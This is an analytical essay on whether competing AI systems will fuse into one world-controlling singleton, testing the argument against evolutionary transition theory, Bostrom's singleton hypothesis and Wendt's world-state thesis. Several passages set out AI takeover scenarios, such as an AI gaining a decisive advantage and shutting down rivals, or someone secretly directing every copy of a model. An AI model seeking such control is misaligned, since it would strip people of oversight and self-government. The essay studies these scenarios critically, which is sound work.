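# Will competing AI systems merge into one? The argument from major evolutionary transitions

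## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Life on Earth has a nested structure. Genes sit in chromosomes, chromosomes in cells, cells in animals and plants, and some animals, such as ants and termites, in colonies. At each level the parts descend from units that once reproduced on their own. Biologists call the events that joined these units major transitions, and they call the larger unit that results, such as an animal or an ant colony, a higher-level individual. Some writers on the future predict from this history that competing AI systems will join up for much the same reasons that cells did, and will keep joining until a single agent controls the world.

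The writer Tim Tyler gives a broad version of the argument in *One Big Orgainsm* (the spelling is his), which describes evolution as building ever more deeply nested organisms. He expects companies to turn into composite organisms made of people and machines, and thinks governments may follow, with companies as their organs. If all life fused into one organism, he says, natural selection might end. The idea that the planet is growing into a single being is older than computers, and the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held a version of it. Merging could be easier for AI systems than it was for cells or people, because programs can exchange information quickly and exact copies of a program can start with the same goals.

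### Selection within groups and between them

Natural selection works on anything that varies, reproduces and passes its traits to its offspring. Organisms and cells do this, and groups sometimes do too, so selection can act at several levels at once and push in different directions.

Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, give a small example. Individuals live in pairs, and each has 3 offspring if nobody helps it. An altruist gives its partner 4 extra offspring and gives up 1 of its own. The results look like this:

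| Pair | Offspring of each member | Offspring of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two non-altruists | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One of each | altruist 2, partner 7 | 9 |
| Two altruists | 6 and 6 | 12 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist has 2 offspring and its partner has 7. This is within-group competition, which favours members who gain at the group's expense. But a pair of altruists has 12 offspring in total, while a pair of non-altruists has 6, so between-group competition favours groups whose members cooperate.

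Which effect wins depends on who pairs with whom. Say that an altruist has an altruistic partner with probability p, and a non-altruist has one with probability q. Altruists then average 2 + 4p offspring and non-altruists 3 + 4q, so altruism spreads when 4(p − q) is greater than 1. If partners meet at random, p equals q and altruism dies out, however productive the altruistic pairs are. The difference p − q is the relatedness of the partners, written r: how much likelier an altruist is than anyone else to have an altruist for a partner. With b for the benefit and c for the cost, the condition becomes

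rb > c

which is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. Here b is 4 and c is 1, so r has to exceed 1/4. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and pass, because 1/2 × 4 is 2, more than the cost of 1. First cousins, at 1/8, fail.

A high r usually comes from family ties, but the algebra above doesn't require them. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the general form of the rule also covers relatedness that comes from something other than kinship. The rule doesn't require living things either. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* reports an experiment on robots with artificial genomes that mutated over the generations. Hamilton's original rule always correctly predicted when altruism would evolve among them, even though their genes interacted in ways that the rule's usual assumptions exclude. This result helps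 the case for applying the theory to software, but an experimenter had set up the robots to reproduce and compete, and commercial AI systems may not do either in the required sense.

Most biologists treat relatedness and levels of selection as two ways of accounting for the same evolutionary change, though Kramer and Meunier note that a growing number disagree.

### What a major transition is

The theory goes back to *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a 1995 book by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. A recent editorial on the field, *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how*, counts eight events in the book. Some are changes in how life stores and passes on information, and others are mergers of free-living units into bigger ones. In a 2022 article with the same title as the book, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that only the mergers should count as major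 transitions. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry defends keeping both kinds, arguing that a new higher-level unit often needs a new way of passing on information. Only the mergers matter for the AI argument, and five of the eight events meet Okasha's definition.

| Before | After | A merger into a new unit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments | Yes |
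| Independent replicators | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, protein as enzyme | No |
| Prokaryotes (simple cells without a nucleus) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus and organelles) | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | No |
| Protists (single-celled eukaryotes) | Animals, plants and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not reproduce | Yes |
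| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, divide a merger into two steps. First, individuals form a cooperative group. Then the group becomes an individual itself, as its members specialise, come to depend on one another, and coordinate through signals. They count the transition as complete when units that used to reproduce independently can do so only as part of the whole, and conflict among them is so slight that the whole behaves as if it had one interest. Kramer and Meunier describe the same change as a shift from groups of individuals to groups as individuals. At first, groups matter because they affect how well their members reproduce, but by the end groups produce new groups.

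Many cooperative groups never complete a major transition. Social aphids have little internal conflict but lack mutual dependence, because their queens can still breed without soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on one another, but between 5 and 14 per cent of them compete to become queens, which wastes labour the colony could use. Slime moulds, whose cells live separately and clump together in hard times, have internal conflict and also lack mutual dependence.

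The second step needs more than Hamilton's rule, which explains when helping is favoured but not when helpers stop having any reason to cheat. If a worker insect's mother mates with one male for life, the worker is related by 1/2 to both its full siblings and its own offspring, so it gains from whatever produces the most young, whoever the parent is. If the mother mates with many males, most of the young are the worker's half-siblings, related to it by 1/4. The worker may still help if its help is productive enough, but it now gains from laying any egg of its own that reduces the colony's output by fewer than two half-siblings. Raising the benefit of cooperation does not remove that incentive, which is why West and colleagues say that a large benefit cannot make up for low relatedness. They find that fully integrated bodies and insect colonies have arisen only from clones or from the families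 of faithful pairs.

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, uses three stages instead of two (formation, maintenance and transformation of the group) and gives conflict a larger role. He is responding mainly to the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who argued that conflict played a minimal role when transitions began. Bourke agrees about multicellular bodies. The cells in the first ones were clones, related to each other by 1, so none had anything to gain from replacing another. He disagrees about insect families, even monogamous ones. A larva that develops as a worker lets a sister breed in its place, giving up offspring (related to it by 1/2) for nieces and nephews (1/4, or slightly more in ants, bees and wasps). A worker that takes over from the founding queen swaps siblings for offspring and loses nothing, but the old queen is left with grandchildren instead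 of children.

Bourke calls these potential conflicts, and many never become actual ones. For example, adults may control what larvae eat and so what the larvae become, and workers in large colonies often destroy one another's eggs. The distinction applies quite directly to AI. Two systems can have different interests and never fight because one lacks the information or power to act on the difference, and an observer who sees no conflict could wrongly conclude that they share a goal.

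The partners may also be related or unrelated. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, as dividing cells do when they form a body. In an egalitarian transition, units of different kinds combine their abilities, as when the eukaryotic cell arose from one simple cell taking in another. According to Szathmáry, kinship is the main control on conflict in fraternal transitions, and fairness in reproduction is the main control in egalitarian ones. If every organelle's line can continue only through the host's offspring, no organelle gains by harming the host.

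It isn't obvious which category rival AI systems belong to. Copies of one model look fraternal, and in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman expected groups of copied minds to evolve members willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. But models from competing companies have overlapping abilities, so they have less to offer each other than host and organelle did, and they need not share goals. They look most like the cells of a slime mould, which are similar, have mixed origins, and gather when it benefits them. West and colleagues report that this kind of gathering has produced only bodies that can break up again. If the rivals do complement each other, mergers between species are a better comparison, but biologists say they still lack a formal theory of how conflict disappears in those mergers.

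### Singletons and Bostrom's historical trend

The argument's political vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine might qualify, so a singleton need not resemble an organism. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

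A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can control all the others. Millidge (2026) thinks this outcome is more likely for AI, partly because the gaps between competitors are small and partly because weaker agents tend to form coalitions against any agent that tries to dominate. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world despite all opposition. Bostrom's note describes something close to this, in which an agency that makes a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up.

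Bostrom also proposes the singleton hypothesis, which is that intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is "more likely true than not", but calls it an open question. His historical evidence is that social units have grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and then to multinational organisations, regional alliances and international bodies. He credits this observation to Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) and extrapolates the trend to a singleton.

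His other reasons are that better surveillance, communication and AI might make central control easier, and that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers struggle with, such as arms races. A catastrophe might also make people willing to create one; the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. But he also says that cryptography could protect people from central control, and that people might deliberately resist a singleton if its disadvantages seem too great.

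This is a trend in human societies. People in a nation state still reproduce individually and have many conflicts with one another, and West and colleagues list humans among the species that have not made a major transition. Bostrom's note treats evolution as a danger. He suggests that a singleton could steer civilisation away from bad evolutionary outcomes, but he does not say that natural selection would produce one. The biological version of the argument adds a claimed mechanism, in which competition between groups favours size and specialisation while something limits competition within them. If the mechanism is real and applies to AI, it helps explain the trend and gives some idea of when it should continue. Otherwise, the comparison with cells and ants is vivid but adds little to Bostrom's case.

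### The four premises

Few of the people who make the argument set it out step by step. A fair reconstruction has four premises.

1. The pattern. In the history of life, competing units have repeatedly fused into higher-level individuals.
2. The causes. General pressures caused this, above all gains from scale and from division of labour, and they also act on AI systems.
3. The obstacles. What hinders fusion in biology, chiefly conflict of interest among the parts, is weaker among AI systems.
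4. No stopping point. The process continues until one unit remains, because no lasting force keeps several in being.

Conclusion: competing AI systems will fuse until a single agent controls the world, which makes it a singleton.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect a multipolar world, such as one with five enormous AI blocs, each formed by merging many former rivals. Only Premise 4 takes the argument from fewer, larger systems to a single one, and it has the least direct support from the major transitions. Those transitions added levels of organization without reducing the top level to a single member. Cells fused into animals and ants formed colonies, but there are still many animals and many competing colonies.

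People differ widely in how confident they are in the conclusion. Brian Christian, in a one-line contribution to the website Edge, asked whether "the unipolar future of a 'singleton'" is "the inevitable destiny" of intelligent life. Bostrom thinks a singleton is somewhat more likely than not, and Tyler calls government organisms possible. Evidence that refuted a claim of inevitability might not change Bostrom's estimate, especially since it doesn't rest on biology.

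### Fusion and conquest

Rivals can become one by fusion, in which they become parts of one agent, or by conquest, in which one rival defeats, displaces or subdues the others. Either could end in a singleton. If a company's AI system gained a decisive strategic advantage and shut down every competitor, that would produce a singleton by conquest, without any merging.

The biological record of major transitions bears mainly on fusion. When one species drives another extinct, biologists do not call it a transition, because no new level of organisation appears. The eukaryotic cell is harder to classify because it began when one cell engulfed another, which resembles conquest. It counts as fusion because the engulfed cell's descendants survived as working parts of the host, with a stake in the whole. They went on reproducing inside it, and today neither can do without the other.

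It is easy to confuse joining with conquest when arguing about AI. Someone may start with cells joining to form a body and end with the strongest AI system eliminating the rest. Premises 1 to 3 are about units that join. Conflicts of interest among units hinder joining, but they don't hinder conquest and might even make it more likely. A forecast of conquest therefore needs other evidence, such as how large a technological lead can grow and whether rivals can combine against the leader.

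Other writers apply the theory of transitions to AI without predicting a merger of rivals. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* counts the emergence of AI as a major transition. The biologist Paul Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), asks whether humans and AI could become parts of a new composite individual. He describes one route in which AI systems that replicate enter partnerships with people, and another in which children inherit AI as part of their development. Both would be fusion, but neither would reduce the number of competing powers to one, because a civilisation could contain billions of these composites.

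### Analogy, extrapolation or shared mechanism

The argument can be an analogy, an extrapolation or a claim about a shared mechanism, and its defenders do not always say which they mean.

Read as an analogy, the argument is that AI systems are like cells in some respects and cells merged, so AI systems may merge too. The analogy is good only if AI systems resemble cells in the features that made cells merge, with no large differences in those features. *The Future of Darwinism*, an essay on the philosopher Brian Tomasik's website, follows the path from cells to states to a possible world government, and notes one such difference between bodies and states. The cells of a body carry out instructions in their shared DNA, while conflicts inside a state drive what the state does. Even a good analogy can hardly show that a merger of AI systems is likely, though it can show that one is worth considering.

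An extrapolation needs a real trend and some reason to think it will continue. Counting levels is not enough to establish the trend. The earliest life was about as simple as life can be, so random change could only lead to greater complexity, and the most complex organisms would have become more complex over time even without any force driving the increase. Okasha also objects, rightly it seems, that a believer in an inherent tendency to merge can cite constraints to explain away every lineage that failed to merge, which makes it hard to see what data would count against the tendency. Szathmary and Maynard Smith, who founded the theory, saw "no theoretical reason" in *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995) to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no empirical evidence that they do.

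Even if the trend were solid, the last step would be uncertain because it differs from the earlier ones. Every higher-level individual so far has belonged to a population of its own kind. In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler describes a universal organism that would fill its whole world, live indefinitely and never reproduce. The biologists' definition of a major transition requires the new unit to reproduce, so this organism would not be the product of one.

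The claim of a shared mechanism is the most demanding and would be the most useful if it succeeded. It requires a theory of transitions that does not depend on what the units are made of. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke 2014) tries to supply one, in terms that apply at any level and to any material. Okasha expects some general principles of this kind to hold across all the transitions but worries that they may be too coarse to explain any particular one. A principle too coarse to explain why the eukaryotic cell arose will not help much in predicting whether two AI companies' systems will merge.

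The difficulty in applying the theory to existing AI is reproduction. Rainey describes today's large language models as persisting without descent. Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over to the next version, but the models do not form a population of parents and offspring on which natural selection could work. A defender can answer that selection happens through markets, since companies copy the models that sell and retire the ones that don't. This does supply variation and unequal copying, but people and firms decide what gets copied for their own reasons, so the unit under selection may be the firm together with its model. Whether AI systems merge would then depend partly on companies and the governments that regulate them, which have interests in staying separate that free-living cells did not have.

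## Theories that the whole planet will become one mind

About seventy years before Maynard Smith and Szathmáry published their theory of major transitions, people were already predicting that life on Earth would become a single being. Writers in geochemistry, theology, cybernetics and political science have made this prediction, but they disagree about what drives the process. This section focuses mainly on the mechanisms they proposed, since some could apply to AI systems and others could not.

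### The noosphere

The word noosphere, from the Greek for mind, came out of discussions in Paris in the 1920s among Teilhard, the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. They used it to mean a layer of thought around the Earth, on top of the layers of rock, water and living things.

Vernadsky proposed a physical mechanism. Living things move huge quantities of matter around the Earth's surface (plants and microbes put the oxygen in the air, for example), and he argued that science and industry had made humanity a geological force of the same kind. In a 1945 paper, he described the noosphere as the biosphere rebuilt by reason, in the interests of humanity as a single whole. The idea that humans are rebuilding the biosphere has held up well. But the unity he described was more a hope than something that followed from his argument, because several hostile powers can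 transform a planet as thoroughly as a united one can.

Teilhard set out his version in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, after his death. He thought that all matter has a rudimentary inner life, which grows as matter becomes more complex. He also proposed a "radial" energy, distinct from the ordinary kind, that draws things towards greater complexity. In his account, a growing population can't spread out for ever on the Earth's closed surface, so minds press closer together until they converge at what he called the Omega Point.

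The biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the English translation in the journal *Mind* in 1961 and called most of it nonsense. He complained that Teilhard claimed to be writing science but used words like energy and force as metaphors, then reasoned as though they had their physical meanings. Nobody can measure radial energy, so nobody can test whether it pulls anything together. This criticism doesn't undermine Teilhard's point about the closed surface, because crowding does bring groups into contact. However, contact leads to wars as well as unions, so Teilhard still needs a mechanism that favours union.

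### Control, links and managers

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, replaced the mysterious energy with control. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he defined a metasystem transition as the appearance of a new level that controls systems of the level below. If S₁ to Sₙ are similar systems and C is a mechanism that controls them, the new system is

S′ = C + (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)

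Turchin read the history of life as a series of these steps. Control of position gives movement, control of movement gives simple responses to stimuli, and control of those responses gives reflexes. Learned association, human thought and culture follow in the same way. Antikythera credits him with anticipating the theory of major transitions and stresses his idea that combined systems survive better because they predict their surroundings better.

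Turchin also noticed that once a control mechanism exists, it is often useful to give it more systems to control, so their number, n, tends to grow. But the definition doesn't limit how many of the larger systems, S′, can exist, and every animal with a brain is one. Turchin expected people to integrate further, perhaps by linking their nervous systems, but this was an additional conjecture.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who worked with Turchin, developed the idea of the global brain, in which people and computers joined by the internet act as the nervous system of a planetary superorganism. He proposed that this brain could learn if links between web pages strengthened with use, as connections between brain cells do. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen tried this on a small network of common English nouns. When a user moved from word A to B and then to C, the program strengthened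 both links and also a direct link from A to C. The network came to reflect the users' associations without anyone designing it to. So a network can learn from its users even if they share no goals, and the internet's users include governments hostile to each other.

John Stewart deals with conflict more directly in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000). He argues that groups need a manager to keep cheats from consuming the gains of cooperation. A manager is anything powerful enough to control a group's members, stop the cheating and reward those who contribute. A manager that lives off what the group produces benefits from making cooperation worthwhile for the members. Stewart thinks genetic material managed the chemistry of early cells in this way, and that rulers and laws manage human societies. In his account, managers with a wider reach produce larger cooperative organisations, up to a planetary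 one, though he says the last steps depend on people understanding the trend and choosing to continue it.

Robert Wright's *Nonzero*, which Bostrom drew on for his extrapolation, relies on game theory. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can all gain or all lose. Writing, money, printing and faster transport let people find mutually beneficial deals at greater distances and with more partners. Societies that exploit these deals tend to outcompete those that don't, so rivalry between groups encourages cooperation within them. Wright expects this to lead towards some form of global governance, although he accepts that a catastrophe could prevent it.

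Stewart and Wright have the best mechanisms of this group, because they identify both a gain and a way for the gain to spread.

### Wendt's five stages

The international relations scholar Wendt (2003) makes the most detailed argument for political unification in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their armies and run their own economies, and no single person would have to be in charge, as long as a common authority made binding decisions about force. A completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would meet this definition.

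Two forces drive the process. The first is anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states. States that fear one another look for better weapons and copy each other's successes, so war becomes more destructive and security requires larger political units. The second is a desire for recognition, an idea Wendt takes from Hegel. People and groups want others to accept them as subjects with rights, whom nobody may kill at will. Those who don't get recognition struggle for it, so unequal orders are hard to maintain.

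| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System of states | Nothing; others are enemies | The strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out and agree to recognise one another |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, but also limited war | War gets costlier and people object to dying in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
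| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | States can still leave, rearm and decide to kill outsiders |
| World state | A common authority over force | Wendt expects it to last, apart from temporary disruptions |

The system can slip backwards or skip stages. For instance, a conqueror might take the whole world at the first stage. Wendt thinks the conquered would eventually break away unless the conqueror recognised them as equals, in which case the world state would already exist. So on his account, conquest produces lasting unity only if it becomes something closer to fusion.

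The move from the third stage to the fourth works partly by selection. Suppose states A and B are at peace and state C threatens only B. If B falls, A will have a hostile neighbour on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. States that act on this reason survive more often than states that don't, and the behaviour spreads.

Wendt calls the move from the fourth stage to the fifth "the most difficult step in the argument", because collective security already gives states most of what they want and they can leave it. He replies that memories of war would discourage a return to the old system, and that states which already defend each other would struggle to justify keeping the duty voluntary. His main reply is that recognition isn't secure if it depends on another state's goodwill. Great powers have the least to gain from giving up their freedom of action, but Wendt expects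 weaker states and groups to acquire more destructive weapons, and medium-sized powers to merge, until refusing to join becomes too dangerous for them.

The arms race can't bring all this about by itself. Wendt points out that nuclear deterrence might lead states to prefer a standoff to surrendering sovereignty. And even if everyone would be better off under a common power, nobody may trust the others enough to submit first. He fills these gaps with the desire for recognition, but that makes the argument hard to apply to AI. Competing AI systems could easily get into an arms race, but it isn't clear that they would want recognition. If only their owners want it, the argument is about people and states, and AI is just another weapon they use.

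Wendt writes that the finished system "will have become an 'individual'", a term he takes from the biologist Leo Buss, who studied how cells came to form bodies. He acknowledges that there would be no outsider to recognise this individual, but answers that its own members would recognise it and that it could define itself in contrast to its violent past.

Wendt later changed the last step of his argument. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he still calls a world state inevitable but says that getting there from a peaceful system of sovereign states requires a moral argument. Liberals believe that everyone has the same basic rights, and democrats believe that power should answer to the people it affects. Immigration controls and the sovereign right to wage war conflict with these principles, so a world of liberal democracies would be at odds with its own principles.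 As a forecast, this seems weaker than the original argument, because it assumes that liberal democracy will spread everywhere and because societies can live with a gap between their principles and their practice for a very long time.

### What Wendt's critics say

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, criticizes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt helped to found constructivism, the school that explains world politics through ideas and identities that people create and can change. Shannon argues that Wendt's theory neglects human choice while also relying on it, and that calling a world state inevitable distracts from the conditions that could make one possible. Wendt's 2003 article had already partly answered the objection about choice by arguing that people choose the route and the speed, even though every route leads to a world state.

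The bigger problem is whether every route leads to the same end. *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, argues that path dependence undermines several theories, including Wendt's. If early events determine which later outcomes are possible, a system may not reach the same end from every starting point.

Keeley, in *To the Pacific?*, suggests that the theory is essentially a claim about stability. A world state would be harder to leave than any other arrangement, so given enough time the system will end up in one. No observation could refute this, because a believer can always ask for more time. Wendt proposed some evidence to examine, including the record of political consolidation and computer simulations, but admitted that perhaps none of it would be decisive.

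Keeley also points out that the system might get stuck somewhere else on the way. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Say that each century there is a 5 per cent chance of a world state forming, and a 5 per cent chance of the world falling into some other condition that it can never leave, such as a permanent standoff or a collapse of civilisation. The chance that a world state ever forms is then only one half, however long anyone waits. More generally, if the two chances are a and b, it is

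a / (a + b)

which equals 1 only when b is zero. To justify "inevitable", Wendt would have to rule out every other trap, and his five stages don't attempt that.

### AI as a partner in symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, gives a more recent account in a 2025 book published by Antikythera. He sees major transitions as new symbioses, in which different kinds of things come to depend on each other and achieve more together. He adds several recent ones to the biologists' list. Farming joined people to crops and animals, and the steam engine joined them to coal-burning machines. He compares this second union to the cell's acquisition of mitochondria. The electrical grid then worked rather like an early nervous system.

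Dependence grew at each step. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed electronics would not affect the Pirahã, a people of the Amazon who can live off the forest without tools. According to Agüera y Arcas, it wouldn't have been a catastrophe for the United States in 1924 either, but today it would cause mass death. AI extends this dependence and adds many new predictors, which he likens to brains. He also thinks transitions are speeding up, because better learners get better at learning and so reach the next transition sooner.

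He predicts many agents, some nested inside others, rather than one. He expects AIs to range from smaller than a human brain to larger, and to rely on people, farms and human culture. Small things do combine into larger ones in his account, but he denies that this puts one species in charge of another, and asks whether farmers control wheat or wheat controls farmers. He also notes that eukaryotes didn't replace bacteria and that social insects didn't replace solitary ones.

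His standard for a transition is looser than that of West and colleagues, who also require conflict among the parts to almost disappear. People and AI systems could become completely dependent on one another while their owners, companies and governments kept fighting.

### A rising maximum and a general trend

All of these writers except Agüera y Arcas reason at some point that because larger units have appeared, a single unit will appear. One problem with this reasoning is that the largest unit can keep growing while most units stay small.

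In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how life can become more complex without any tendency to do so. He used the example of a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, even though he has no tendency to move towards it. Similarly, life can't become simpler than a certain minimum, but it can become more complex.

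The highest level of organisation that any lineage has reached can rise even when the odds favour decline. For example, a lineage might have a 10 per cent chance in each period of moving up a level and, unless it is already at level 1, a 20 per cent chance of moving down. In the long run, half of all lineages would be at level 1, a quarter at level 2, an eighth at level 3 and so on. Out of a thousand lineages, one or two would usually be at level 10 or above, and out of a million, one or two would usually be at level 20 or above. Someone who looked only at the highest lineage as life diversified would see steady progress, even though every lineage above level 1 was twice as likely to move down as up.

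If life had a general trend towards larger units, small units would tend to form larger ones or disappear. Bacteria have done neither, so the history of life gives little support to such a trend. It doesn't rule out a push towards larger units in particular lineages. Wright replied to Gould that arms races supply such a push, because predators and prey must keep adapting to each other's improvements.

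States fit the idea of a general trend better than organisms do. Land is limited, and almost all of the small independent communities that once existed now lie inside some state. Wendt asks why this consolidation would stop, for example at two powers that balance each other forever. It might stop because the last few states are each strong enough to avoid being absorbed, so the fall from many to few doesn't show that only one will remain. AI systems could resemble either organisms or states. If small models can keep running cheaply beside giant ones, they are like bacteria, which survive alongside larger organisms. If all AI systems have to compete for the same limited supply of chips and electricity, they look more like states competing for land.

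### Gains that remain until the end

The defenders' best reply is that wider cooperation brings real gains, so selection can favor it, and that some of these gains remain available as long as there are two separate powers. Suppose each of two powers can take an action that gives it 3 units of benefit but does 2 units of damage to each of them. Each gains 1 on balance from its own action, so both act. Both then suffer the damage twice and end up with 3 − 4, or −1. A single agent that cared about both territories would refrain, leaving each with 0. Pollution and arms races have roughly this structure. These gains give units a reason to join up wherever they start, so the wall in Gould's example doesn't explain them away.

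Still, the two powers could get the same result by signing and enforcing a treaty, without becoming one agent. The gain gives them a reason to cooperate, but it favours merging only where treaties are too hard to enforce.

It is also hard to explain how selection would favour the final merger. Competition among a thousand groups can favour the cooperative ones without anyone understanding why. But when only two groups are left, there is no population of united worlds to compare with divided ones, so somebody has to foresee the benefit of merging and negotiate for it. Stewart accepts this when he says that people must choose to complete the process. AI systems might be better than people at foreseeing such gains and negotiating for them, but the same abilities would help them write treaties that let them stay separate.

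## How far a singleton resembles an organism

The argument uses biological evidence about higher-level individuals to support a conclusion about a singleton, a concept from political theory. The evidence supports that conclusion only as far as the two concepts overlap.

### What each concept requires

Biologists identify a higher-level individual partly by its place in a population. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey asks whether the whole itself reproduces and passes on its traits. Wholes must produce new wholes that resemble them, and differences among them must affect how many offspring they leave. Ant colonies pass this test because they produce new colonies.

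A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could control its domain and fend off every threat without having parents or offspring. It could also be full of conflict. Biologists expect the parts of an individual to have almost stopped competing, but Bostrom compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, where people pursue their own goals and often oppose one another.

Being a singleton is in one respect more demanding than being an organism, because a singleton has to be an agent. Moss is an organism but makes no real decisions. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, raises a related question about people and AI: if the two together became something like an evolutionary individual, what further organisation would make them a single thinking being?

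Singletons and organisms both involve coordination. In Bostrom's account, any singleton could solve coordination problems for the whole world, and a body does something similar for its cells. But companies and armies coordinate their members too, so the resemblance doesn't show that a singleton would form the way organisms did.

### Every transition created a population

A new unit must reproduce to count as a higher-level individual, so every known transition ended with many such units. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) defines a major transition as "the emergence of a new population of evolutionary individuals". *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) likewise describes each new level as a new population of reproducing, evolving entities. None of the five mergers that fit Okasha's definition produced a sole survivor.

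The transitions therefore give no direct support to Premise 4. All five cases count against it, but they are weaker evidence than that number suggests, because biologists wouldn't have called an event a transition if it had produced one enormous unit that never reproduced. Still, nobody has found such a unit in the history of life, even among events not classed as transitions.

All living eukaryotes descend from one ancestral population, and so do all living animals. Each population was a sole survivor only as a line of descent, which then split into a vast number of species, many of which eat one another. The AI counterpart would be a multipolar world in which every system descended from one company's model but rival owners used the descendants against each other.

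A better reply is that no organism was ever in a position to be the only one. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they need about a quarter of a second to run the length of a large whale. Light in an optical fibre gets halfway round the Earth in about a tenth of a second, so a planet-sized AI system might pass messages from end to end faster than a whale can. If organisms reproduce partly because they can't keep growing, an AI system might keep growing instead. This could be right, but it is an engineering argument for why the biological record might not apply to AI. The argument from major transitions relies on that record, so it is awkward for its last step to need an exception to it.

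### Five hard cases

Some of Bostrom's singletons look even less like organisms than a world government does. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise be almost undetectable. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, they and those values would together be an "agency" in his broad sense, with no central authority.

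He also suggests that a moral code could become a singleton by enforcing itself. The code would tell its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Suppose that following it costs an agent 1 unit, and that preferential treatment from everyone would be worth 5. If a share x of agents follow the code, joining pays when

5x > 1

or once more than a fifth of agents have joined. Below that point, followers do better to give up and the code dies out. Above it, each new follower makes joining more attractive to the rest, so the code can spread to everyone without a ruler. This only works if followers can tell who is really complying. The code must also be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the world, which a rule like "keep your promises" would not.

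| Case | Higher-level individual? | Singleton? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ant colony | Yes. Colonies found new colonies, and the workers' fate depends on the whole | No. It has neighbours that it can't control |
| A world federation | No. It has no offspring, and its citizens have their own | Yes, if no member or outsider can challenge it |
| A universally enforced moral code | No. Its followers stay separate and can compete in any way the code allows | Yes, if it is prescriptive enough |
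| A dominant AI that tolerates internal diversity | No. It doesn't reproduce, and the agents inside it have conflicting goals | Yes |
| A million copies of one model, owned by rival customers | No. The copies work for opposing ends, and they don't reproduce as a group | No. No single agency directs them all |

The dominant AI could contain a Darwinian population. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity by running evolutionary algorithms, which vary programs and keep the best ones. Competition would then continue inside the singleton for as long as the singleton allowed it.

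The million copies are a harder case because they look like the cells of a body. The only reason clones in a body have no reason to compete is that helping one another passes on the genes they share. A copy of an AI model that helps a rival customer's copy doesn't increase the number of copies by doing so, because that number depends on what customers pay for and what the developer decides to run. The answer in the last column would change if the developer could secretly direct every copy and nobody else could resist. In that case the developer, or whoever had taken control of the copies, would be the candidate for a singleton.

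None of the five cases gets a yes in both columns, though such a case is possible. Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect one another. A world-controlling agent might send out descendants that ended up beyond its reach, and these might vary and have descendants of their own. They would be a population of a sort, but they could never compete with each other, because if two of them could reach one another, neither would be a singleton.

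### Which AI unit would be the cell

Anyone who applies the theory to AI has to decide what corresponds to the cell. It could be a running copy of a model, the model itself, the company that owns it or the state the company belongs to.

Running copies are the most numerous of these, and often the shortest-lived. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler on systems that call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. Unlike a cell, which can leave daughter cells, a copy usually leaves nothing behind, even when it does its task well. If we treat copies as the cells despite this difference, the body is a company's whole fleet of copies. On this reading, much of the merging has already happened, and the result is several rival fleets.

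Models have something closer to descent, since developers build new versions out of old ones. But Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI companies also borrow ideas from competitors, especially where some of them publish their models, so a new model can inherit traits from many sources at once. Bacteria also swap genes and still evolve by natural selection, so mixed descent doesn't rule selection out, but it makes it harder to tell which lineage is spreading most successfully.

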